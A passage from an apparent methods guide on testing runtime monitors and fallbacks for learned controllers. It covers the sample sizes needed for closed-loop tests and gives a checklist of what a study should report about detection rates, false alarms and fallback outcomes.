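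Closed-loop tests need many episodes when harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fallback halves an event rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 47,000 episodes with the fallback on and as many with it off. Using disturbances that often lead to harm makes the test practical, but the result then applies only to those disturbances. Buffer times are still useful alongside closed-loop tests because they help explain why a fallback failed, for instance because the alarm was late.

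### What a study should report

- The intended use, the disturbances, who chose them and why, and the kinds of novelty that the tests left out.
- The definition of the safety-critical event, the step at which the log records it, and the length of a step in seconds.
- The number of separately trained controllers, and whether the tested one is the one that will go into operation.
- The threshold, the data behind it, and the share of undisturbed episodes with at least one alarm.
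- For each disturbance, the number of episodes, events and preventable events.
- The warning curve over all events, with separate counts of late and absent alarms.
- The fallback, the full range of required buffers, and the delays from the sensor reading to the completed response.
- The in-time detection rate over all events and over preventable events, with 95% intervals that allow for related episodes.
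- The same rate for random alarms and for a timer, each with the detector's false-alarm rate per episode.
- The share of disturbed episodes without an event in which the detector raised an alarm.
- The outcome of the replay check, including whether the observations matched.
- Events and finished tasks with the fallback on and off, including any events that the fallback caused.
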